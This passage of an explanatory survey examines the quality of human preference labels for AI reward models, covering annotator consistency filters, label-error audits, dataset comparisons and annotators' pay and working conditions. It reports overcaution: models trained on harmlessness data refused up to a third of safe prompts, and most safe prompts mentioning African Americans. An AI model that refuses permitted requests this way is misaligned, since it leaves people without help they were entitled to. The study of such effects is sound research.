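inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that annotator's ratings

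A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings within a theme are no more alike than ratings picked at random. Most annotators had ratios below 1.

According to the paper's summary, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. The details support smaller effects. The 13.19 points are the gap between annotators below the median ratio and those above it, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

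To decide whether each PluriHarms prompt was harmful, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Keeping only the more consistent annotators therefore changed about 11% of verdicts, while the published 18.6% is close to the sum of both counts (28 of 150). Some of these flips would probably occur with any random half of the annotators, because close verdicts change easily, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

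A more basic problem is that the ratio compares ratings of different prompts, so it can penalize an annotator for distinguishing between them. Suppose two annotators rate five prompts about weapons, ordered from mildest to worst, and five everyday prompts.

| | Weapons prompts | Everyday prompts | Average rating | Ratio for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | All 0 | 50 | 0 |
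| Permissive annotator | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | All 0 | 20 | About 1.7 |

The strict annotator, who objects to the whole subject, looks consistent, while the permissive one, who objects only to the worst requests, looks erratic, even though both could give the same ratings a month later. In PluriHarms, annotators with higher ratios did tend to rate prompts as less harmful (correlation −0.65). PluriHarms interprets this as unstable judgment that leans toward permissiveness, but a stable difference of opinion would produce the same pattern.

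The paper's other results don't settle the matter. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so the filter doesn't remove an obvious demographic group, though it could still remove people who share a view about harm. The researchers also report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, which suggests that carelessness isn't the whole explanation.

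Repeating items would help separate the two explanations without penalizing unusual tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

The existing data would allow an easier check. Random clicks on a 100-point scale average about 50, so careless people should rate dangerous prompts lower than others do and harmless prompts higher. Permissive people should also rate dangerous prompts lower, but they should not rate harmless ones higher. Until someone runs this check, developers who apply the filter can't rule out that they are making a model stricter by excluding people who disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering improves reward models.

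### Labels that differ from their neighbors

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find labeling errors without collecting new labels. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared its label with those of the closest texts. They assumed that close neighbors share the same true label. This let them treat neighbors as extra annotators and estimate the error rate from how often the labels matched, much as one can from agreement between people.

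In the simplest case, with two labels and random errors, an 82% match rate between neighbors' labels implies that 10% of labels are wrong. The algorithm then ranks the examples by how well their labels agree with their neighbors' labels and flags the lowest-ranked ones, up to the estimated number of errors.

The researchers applied this to 11 sets of safety labels and flagged an average of 6.16% of the labels. The seven sets drawn from news-site comments averaged about 4.1%. The four dialogue sets averaged 9.7%: 4.46% for Safe RLHF, 6.96% for BeaverTails, and 12.36% and 15.11% for two sets from Anthropic. People did not fully check the flagged labels.

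The assumption that neighboring examples share the same correct label is doubtful for dialogue. A refusal to explain how to pick a lock and instructions for picking it may share most of their words but deserve opposite labels. If every label were correct but 18% of neighboring pairs truly differed, the simple calculation would still report 10% errors. The method is more useful for choosing which examples people should check. In a case study on toxic comments, it cut the human effort needed to find the same number of missed cases by about 90%.

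The highest figure, 15.11%, is also questionable because Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons record only which of two responses was less harmful, while Zhu and colleagues classify single conversations as harmful or harmless. One of their examples of an error is a conversation labeled "harmless" in which the assistant explains how to drug someone. That response is plainly harmful, but the annotator may have been right to choose it over something worse.

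### Chosen responses that are bad in themselves

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited how often the better response was still a bad one. They read 400 conversations from the same harmlessness data to develop categories, then classified about 4,200 randomly selected responses that Anthropic's annotators had preferred as less harmful.

| Category | What the preferred response did | Share |
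|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the request was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Produced nonsense, repeated the question, failed to understand or asked for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Complied with the harmful request or expressed hateful opinions | 43.7% |

A label shows only that the chosen response was better than the other one, so these figures don't mean that 88% of the labels are wrong. The problem is the responses themselves, which came from models that produced little except compliant or confused answers. An option to reject both responses would have exposed such cases. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference gives annotators this option for pairs so bad that picking a winner is pointless, and the project excludes those judgments.

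The categories are also rough. Only one auditor read each conversation, and only once. Some prompts were harmless, such as a question about whether time flows only forward, and an ordinary answer to that question doesn't clearly fit any category. A request for more information may also be the right response to a vague prompt.

Training on such data can harm a model even when every label is correct. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small older models by direct preference optimization, once on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons alone and once on the full dataset. Training on the full dataset raised refusals of unsafe prompts from under 2% to between 44% and 63%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from about 0.1% to between 16% and 34%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so these figures include some apologies for not understanding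 the prompt. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of one model's responses after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. The researchers think the model probably learned this from the many preferred responses that only expressed confusion.

The same model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts than in the helpfulness prompts, so a model can learn to treat these words as signs of harm. To test this, the researchers removed every prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms. Refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% in one model and from 26% to 21% in another, but rose slightly in the third. Checking only whether annotators chose the less harmful response would not have revealed this problem.

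### Whether strong preferences are more reliable

Most datasets can't show whether an annotator would repeat a choice, but some record how much better the annotator judged the chosen response to be. Meta's report on Llama 2 gives how often its reward models predicted the annotator's choice at each of four levels of preference strength.

| Annotator's judgment | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
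| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

When annotators reported only the weakest preference, the models predicted their choices little better than chance. These labels aren't necessarily mistakes, because careful people will split nearly evenly between two responses that are almost equally good, and no model can predict their choices well. Meta also trained the models to score the two responses further apart when the annotator reported a stronger preference, which may partly explain why the models did worse on weak ones.

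An audit can compare annotators with each other instead of relying on a model. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) did this in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, using HelpSteer3-Preference, which releases individual annotators' judgments on a scale from −3 to 3. They set aside one annotator's judgment and kept the case only if all the others preferred the same response. When the others' preference was weak, averaging 1 to 1.5 points, the withheld annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time. When it was stronger, the withheld annotator agreed in all 3,929 judgments.

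Perfect agreement on that scale is suspicious, and NVIDIA's practice of keeping only the three closest judgments probably explains it. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the company also discarded comparisons where those three were more than two points apart. If it applied the same limit to the later dataset, a disagreement over which response was better would remain only if every answer was 1 or −1. For example, if two annotators answered 2, a third who preferred the other response would have to answer −1 or lower, at least three points away, and the comparison would be discarded.

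The filter would then produce the 100% figures whatever the annotators were like. Khorasani and colleagues warn that their result applies only where the remaining annotators agree, but a fair test would need the judgments that NVIDIA removed.

### Comparing datasets by the models they produce

A developer can also judge a dataset by training a reward model on it. Wang and colleagues trained the same model, Llama 3 70B, on two other datasets besides comparing HelpSteer2 with HelpSteer. The table shows the RewardBench scores by category. "Chat" pairs a good response with a bad one, "Chat-Hard" pairs a good response with an excellent one, and "Prior Sets" collects older preference tests.

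| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 66.5 |
| HelpSteer | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 67.7 |
| Open Assistant | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 66.7 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

In their HelpSteer2-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues cite the Chat-Hard results as evidence that data quality matters. The three earlier datasets scored below 60%, while HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The gap is far too large to be chance, but as with the overall scores, quality control is only one possible cause.

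| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer | Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Mostly from ChatGPT users, spread over about 1,000 topics | Business tasks, such as summarizing documents | Conversations that annotators held for the project |
| Responses | Several generations of models, and some people | One model | Anthropic's models of 2022 |
| Labels | Ratings of five qualities | Ratings of five qualities | A choice between two responses |
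| Size | 10,681 pairs | Over 37,000 rated responses | Over 160,000 comparisons |

HelpSteer2's responses are three times as long as HelpSteer's, at about 1,490 characters against 500. The team tuned the learning rate on HelpSteer2 and reused it for the other datasets, which may have put those datasets at a disadvantage.

The responses probably matter a great deal. A reward model can't easily learn to tell good responses from excellent ones if it has seen few excellent ones, and Wang and colleagues explain the Chat-Hard result by saying that HelpSteer2 mainly teaches this distinction. On Chat, where one response is plainly bad, HelpSteer2 had no advantage. Open Assistant, a dataset of uneven quality produced by volunteers, almost matched HelpSteer2 on reasoning.

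NVIDIA could isolate the effect of quality control by training one model on a single randomly chosen raw label per HelpSteer2 pair and another on the filtered labels for the same pairs.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

Those filtered labels depend on a decision to treat disagreement as noise. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues removed about 10% of comparisons because annotators disagreed too widely, and another 22% of samples because their judgments averaged roughly zero. This raised the weighted kappa from 0.49 to 0.88. The argument for filtering is that when annotators can't agree on which response is better, the developer can't be confident that either one is, and picking a label anyway may train the reward model on a false preference.

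Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that the right way to handle disagreement between annotators depends on the question. Some questions have an observable answer, such as whether an email mentions thirty days, so disagreement means that somebody made a mistake. Others have clear guidelines but leave some cases open, such as what an ambiguous image shows. A third kind, such as whether a remark is sexist, requires people to draw on their own experience and beliefs, and the developer should record their disagreement. As a warning against pursuing agreement for its own sake, Kraus and Kroll cite a study of television violence whose detailed rules led raters to agree on putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

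They also reject the opposite extreme of keeping every label, because some disagreement always comes from fatigue, slips and unclear guidelines.

A calculation shows why telling the two apart matters. Suppose three annotators compare the landlord emails, each has a 70% chance of choosing the civil one, and every preference is slight. They split two to one 63% of the time, and NVIDIA's rule deletes those comparisons because the average rounds to zero. In 93% of the remaining comparisons, all three annotators chose the civil email.

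If the other 30% of choices were mistakes, the filter raised the accuracy of the labels from 70% to 93%. If they came from people who wanted the angry email, the filter cut those people's share of the labels from 30% to 7% and tripled the score gap that a reward model would learn, from 0.85 to 2.54. The clicks and the rise in agreement are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from either which one happened.

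Kraus and Kroll suggest running a small pilot and asking whether clearer instructions would resolve the disagreements. This works for misunderstandings, but annotators may then agree only because they are following the instructions, as with BeaverTails' rule on neutrality. Repeating comparisons under the same instructions is a better test.

As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, however, repeats can't detect annotators who interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, since each of them may be consistent. Interviews or written reasons could reveal these differences, but only if the developer collects them during annotation. An outside auditor has only what the developer released, which for most preference datasets is a single label per comparison with no record of who disagreed.

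## What records, surveys and reporting show about pay and who does the work

Few released datasets include what annotators earned or how many labels each person produced. Developers' appendices, journalism and surveys of workers supply some of that information. These sources describe who does the work and under what conditions, but they hardly ever include how accurate the labels were, so most claims that pay affects data quality are inferences.

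### Piece rates and hourly pay in two projects

For its 2022 assistant, Anthropic sent high-priority tasks to about 30 annotators, whom it chose mainly by spot-checking their writing. Roughly half worked through Mechanical Turk, which pays a piece rate, and the others through Upwork, where Anthropic could easily pay by the hour. Bai and colleagues report that the Mechanical Turk group usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons and the Upwork group the rest. Because the groups were about the same size, the average Mechanical Turk annotator usually produced about four to six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork annotator.

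Bai and colleagues explain that Mechanical Turk workers tended to take on more of the available work, and that their pay rewarded quicker conversations. The published shares don't show whether these workers did more only by working longer or also by working faster. An annotator who works four times as long at the same speed may read just as carefully as before, but one who works twice as long at twice the speed probably doesn't.

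The researchers also found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on platforms such as Upwork, because they could pay by the hour there. Their view deserves some weight because they had read many of the conversations, but they judged quality mainly from the writing and did not measure how pay affected the labels. The two platforms may also attract different people. Late in the project, only the Upwork annotators could edit a response, which produced a comparison between the edit and the original.

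A piece rate can also cut someone's earnings for reasons outside their control. A task that pays $1 and takes three minutes earns an annotator $20 an hour. If a slower model stretches the task to four minutes, the annotator earns $15 an hour unless they read faster. Anthropic's annotators reported such a slowdown, and the company raised its rates. It also paid frequent bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who ran into technical problems, and tried to keep everyone's pay well above California's minimum wage. A developer that made no such corrections would give annotators more reason to rush.

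OpenAI paid WebGPT's 56 contractors by the hour, which gave them no reason to rush, but the five most active supplied about half of the data. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons, at ten minutes each, and 6,200 demonstrations of a person searching the web and writing an answer, at 15 minutes each. That comes to about 5,100 hours, so each of the top five would have worked roughly 500 hours, or three months full-time.

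This concentration matters because a person's habits don't cancel out over that person's own labels, however many there are. One way to express it is

effective number of annotators = 1 / (sum of the squares of each annotator's share of the data)

Ten people who do equal shares of the work count as ten. If WebGPT's top five contractors supplied 10% each and the other 51 about 1% each, the 56 count as 18. Anthropic's 30 select annotators count as about 21 if everyone within each group did the same amount. Both figures are upper limits, since the real shares were surely less even. A developer could reduce the problem under either kind of pay by capping how many labels it accepts from one person.

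OpenAI also surveyed its contractors about the job. Three times during the project, it sent a questionnaire to everyone who had completed at least 32 tasks, and it received 41 ratings of each statement. The vast majority said they enjoyed the work and felt fairly paid, though a significant minority found it repetitive. The sample excluded people who left during or soon after the trial period, and those who stayed were answering the organization that paid them. The questionnaire also asked about shortcuts people had used to finish faster. Those answers would have been more useful for judging quality than the satisfaction ratings, but Nakano and colleagues published only the ratings.

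### What US data workers report

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives a much bleaker picture. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), part of the Communications Workers of America, published it with the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. Respondents worked for 28 firms, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Some compared or rated AI responses, but others rated search results, wrote content or evaluated online safety.

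| Subject | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Pay | A median of $15 an hour, for 29 paid hours a week |
| Waiting for tasks | 66% wait at least three hours a week, and only 30% receive pay for waiting |
| Training | 26% received no pay for it, and 36% found it ineffective |
| Qualification tests | 53% receive no pay for taking them |
| Time targets | 69% have to meet them, and more than half of this group say they are often too short |
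| Standards for keeping the job | 14% find them completely clear |
| Suspension | 31% have experienced it, 88% of them without pay |

Unpaid time lowers the effective hourly wage. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 an hour and spends another eight hours waiting without pay makes $11.76 an hour overall. Independent contractors reported a higher median wage ($20.50) than part-time employees ($14.60), but 56% of contractors had trained without pay, compared with 10% of full-time employees.

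Longer qualification tests may deter candidates with better options if the developer doesn't pay for the time. At three minutes per comparison, a test of 100 items takes five hours. One worker told the researchers that people can pass an unpaid test and then receive no work at all. OpenAI, by contrast, paid for WebGPT's trial period.

Time targets can turn an hourly wage into a piece rate. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no pay for time over the limit. At $14 an hour, five minutes are worth $1.17. An annotator who takes ten minutes over each item earns $7 an hour, so the incentive to hurry is the same as under a piece rate of $1.17. A former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described tasks that expired after an hour or two and then paid nothing, even when the model caused the delay. A developer may therefore believe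 it is paying for annotators' time when its supplier is in effect paying them per item.

Several interviewees described review systems they found arbitrary. A GlobalLogic worker had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of responses in the daily work. That would be a strange target for preference judgments, since even researchers on the same project often disagree about them. A business specialist on Outlier recalled being marked down by a reviewer who lacked that expertise. Managers advised completing more tasks to raise the average, because appeals took too much labor.

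AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that such conditions could harm the quality of AI systems. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the conditions without testing any labels. A fact-checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. This person had seen many revisions of the instructions, but probably not a representative sample of other people's mistakes.

The survey's 160 respondents weren't a random sample, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to hear about the survey and answer it. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The report also contains small inconsistencies, such as putting the share of independent contractors at 23% in one place and 19% in another. The survey is good evidence that these conditions exist at several large suppliers, but not of how common they are. OpenAI's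 questionnaire has the opposite weakness, because it reached only people who had stayed.

### What Mechanical Turk workers report

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers on the platform about pay and honesty. They accepted US workers who had completed at least 100 tasks and had an approval rate of at least 97%. Of the 207 responses, they dropped 59 (29%) as spam or incomplete.

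Nearly half of the remaining respondents reported giving false answers to demographic questions. Age questions prompted false answers from 52%, gender questions from 42%, and education questions from 32%. Privacy was the main reason, and 80% said they would lie if they felt a question violated their privacy. The survey asked which kinds of question lead people to lie, but not how often they lie, so the figures don't give the share of false answers in any particular dataset.

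False answers can hide real differences between groups. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and a share m of each group reports being in the other. Then

observed difference = (1 − 2m) × true difference

If m is 20%, a true difference of 10 percentage points in how often men and women prefer a response appears as 6 points. A developer could conclude that the groups mostly agree when they don't. It could also believe its annotators matched the population when only their reported demographics did, which would undermine any claim that they represent the public. Huang and colleagues recommend asking fewer personal questions, explaining why each is necessary, and letting people decline to answer.

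This survey is hard to rely on because its respondents admit to lying in surveys. About 70% of them said they earned more on Mechanical Turk than they could elsewhere, which looks odd because an earlier study that the researchers cite put the median wage there at $1.77 an hour. The respondents may have been unusually successful or had very poor alternatives, but some may have answered carelessly.

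The median respondent would not work for less than $12 an hour. Of those surveyed, 73% said bonuses would increase their effort and 49% said higher regular pay would, although some doubted that unfamiliar employers would pay promised bonuses. The researchers recommend about $15 an hour and advise against paying much more, because they believe very high pay lowers quality. Their evidence is a worker's comment that "extremely high pay rates cause rushing" and an earlier anecdotal report that high pay attracts cheats. They did not vary pay or measure anyone's accuracy.

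The worker said people rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them all. High pay increases this competition, but the competition occurs only because everyone draws from the same limited supply of tasks. A developer could pay well and avoid the rush by reserving a fixed number of tasks for each annotator.

Respondents also objected to two common quality checks. More than half (56%) considered it unreasonable to require Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, which Amazon has reportedly not awarded since 2019. If so, Anthropic's use of it in 2022 excluded everyone who had joined in the previous few years, however capable. When a task had a minimum completion time, 42% said they did other things until it had passed, so workers who know about the minimum can get past this check by waiting.

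### Professionals hired by the hour

Developers now also buy work from bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, recruited through firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, as Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported. Slashdot's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, gives some of the rates. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reported that Mercor and similar platforms were still offering professionals $100 an hour or more. The table's highest rate for lawyers comes from EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*.

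| Work | Hourly rate | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Data workers in the union survey, 2025 | $15 | Median that workers reported |
| Mercor contracts, late 2025 | $20 to $185 | Advertised |
| Civil rights attorneys, October 2026 | Up to $400 | Advertised |
| Start-up chief executives and venture capitalists at Surge AI, late 2025 | Up to $1,000 | Advertised |

An advertised maximum is a poor guide to what most people earn, which also depends on how many hours they get. In late 2025, Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, according to Slashdot. The company has said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If both figures describe roughly the same period, the average contractor received about $350 a week, or $250 if the payments covered only working days. At $50 an hour, that is five to seven hours of work a week.

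Mercor's figure of 30,000 appears in a 2026 feature by Josh Dzieza for The Verge. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, most of whom used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Many of them wrote difficult prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria instead of choosing between two responses as they had before. Other workers then applied or reviewed the criteria. Preference annotation is therefore only part of what these firms sell, and some of the highest rates may be for other work.

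People who take these jobs include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). A New York Times feature, also published in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), describes start-ups paying professionals to teach their own jobs to AI models. Journalists are well suited to judging responses because the task resembles editing. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes the task as deciding whether a text is clear and accurate, among other things.

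Educated annotators are not new. WebGPT's contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree. In WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, a researcher describes a survey of more than 5,000 people on data-work platforms in Europe, many of them highly educated but with weak ties to the ordinary job market, such as migrants and family caregivers. The newer firms differ mainly in recruiting for a specific profession and paying more for it.

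Paying for expertise improves labels only if the developer uses that expertise. A worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a project had recruited specialists in particular areas of biology, then gave almost all of them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. None of the reports on pay compares a lawyer's labels with those of a lower-paid generalist.

### Hiring, interruptions and races for work

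Recruitment can be largely automatic. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a content marketer called Katya in the article, clicked an ad for copywriting jobs starting at $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, which told her to do an on-camera interview with an AI, and she closed the page. A few weeks later she got a message inviting her to apply, and this time she did the interview. The AI asked specific questions about her résumé. Such an interview can establish what someone has done but doesn't test how they judge responses. Some weeks later, Mercor offered her a job on condition that she submit to a background check and install monitoring software.

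Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor canceled it a few days later. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes similar experiences in *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), an essay for WIRED and the Economic Hardship Reporting Project. She writes that she took 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months. One project was supposed to provide 20 hours a week for two months, or about 160 hours. She writes that she worked ten hours a week for two weeks, 20 hours in total, before it ended one morning without notice.

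Mercor responded to Fowler's account by saying it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change", and other companies responded similarly, according to Longreads (2026). Mercor also says that contractors choose when and how much to work. It does not dispute in either reply that projects end abruptly. Excerpts and copies of Fowler's essay on other sites add no independent evidence because they repeat the same account.

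Short projects could lower quality because annotators leave before they have learned the job. BeaverTails' annotators improved over two months of frequent feedback, and someone who works for two weeks gets little of that practice. Frequent cancellations should also weaken the threat of removal, since annotators have less future work to lose. These are inferences, and neither Dzieza nor Fowler had access to data that could test them.

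Pay can also fall. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project that paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour to tag Instagram videos for Meta. It then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour, a cut of 24%. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said demands had increased while time allowances and pay shrank. The article doesn't compare the quality of the work before and after such a cut, so it can't show whether people became less careful. People with better options may also have left after the cut, changing who did the work.

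Even hourly pay doesn't stop workers from racing for tasks when there are too few. On Katya's next project, evaluating chatbot conversations, managers announced when new tasks would arrive. Hundreds of people might be waiting, and they worked as fast as they could until the tasks ran out. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center describes a similar race at Mindrift, another supplier. To show interest in a project called "Elephant", workers had to post elephant emojis under an announcement, and those who were too slow missed out. Both suppliers allocated work by speed, which has no obvious connection with judgment. People with children or another job presumably lose more of these races, so the method also affects whose preferences a developer collects.

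### Spam, chatbots and misleading time records

The best-documented case of spam in these sources is the Mechanical Turk survey itself, where an approval rate of 97% did not keep out bad responses. Huang and colleagues identified spam by reading the answers to compulsory open questions, and note that the same people might have gone unnoticed in a rating task. The 59 responses they removed included incomplete ones as well as spam. If all 59 people had clicked at random on preference comparisons, no single label would have looked wrong, but 14% of the labels would have been reversed, and a true 90% preference would have appeared as about 79%.

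Account sharing, where one person passes the qualification test and another does the work, is a kind of fraud that is even harder to detect. Neither survey gives a rate for it, and a label doesn't show who entered it. A developer could look for a sudden change in an annotator's accuracy on gold questions, but tiredness or a move to a harder subject might cause the same change in an honest annotator.

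Chatbots have made copying easier. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West that 33–46% of workers on a Mechanical Turk task in 2023 used a language model to summarize text. That figure doesn't apply directly to preference annotation. Choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, so workers have less reason to use a model, but those who do leave no text for a detector to check.

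Copying can also make a dataset look better. Suppose annotators agree with one another, and with a popular chatbot, on 63% of comparisons. If 40% of them start copying the chatbot's choices, the overall agreement rate rises to about 69%, because two copiers always agree. A developer that checked only agreement would see an improvement, even though the chatbot's choices had replaced two-fifths of the human judgments.

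In Dzieza's article, a retail specialist hired to write requests that would defeat an AI model admits to using chatbots for the work. The target time for each task had fallen from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. The specialist turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make a prompt too hard for them to answer, then used another chatbot to check whether the prompt sounded machine-written and help make it sound more human. This case shows how a shorter deadline can lead to prohibited use of AI, but not how often it does. The article doesn't report whether the resulting prompts were worse.

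Data companies strictly forbid workers from using AI to do the work, because the companies are selling verified human expertise. Their employees describe a constant struggle to screen out AI-generated work. The companies defend monitoring software as necessary to record hours accurately and prevent cheating. The software Mercor used recorded activity on workers' computers, and the company could deduct time it classed as unproductive.

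But monitoring gives people a reason to hide honest work. A television producer told Dzieza about switching off the monitoring software while reading instructions, and about working unpaid after the target time had passed, to avoid being dropped for slowness. The producer would then appear to have finished quickly and barely read the guidelines. On Mechanical Turk, some people wait out a minimum time, which can make a careless worker look thorough. Completion times could therefore mislead developers who use them to identify careless annotators or set the next project's targets. Gold questions and repeated comparisons would give better evidence of attention.

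Andrew Lauzon, who rated AI responses for Google through GlobalLogic, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that managers told workers who didn't know something to "just ask Gemini" and move on within five minutes, because they wanted as many ratings as possible. The union report includes no reply from either company. It also doesn't compare ratings made with Gemini's help against independent research, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. If Lauzon's description is right, Google was paying for human checks on its models that partly repeated Gemini's own output.
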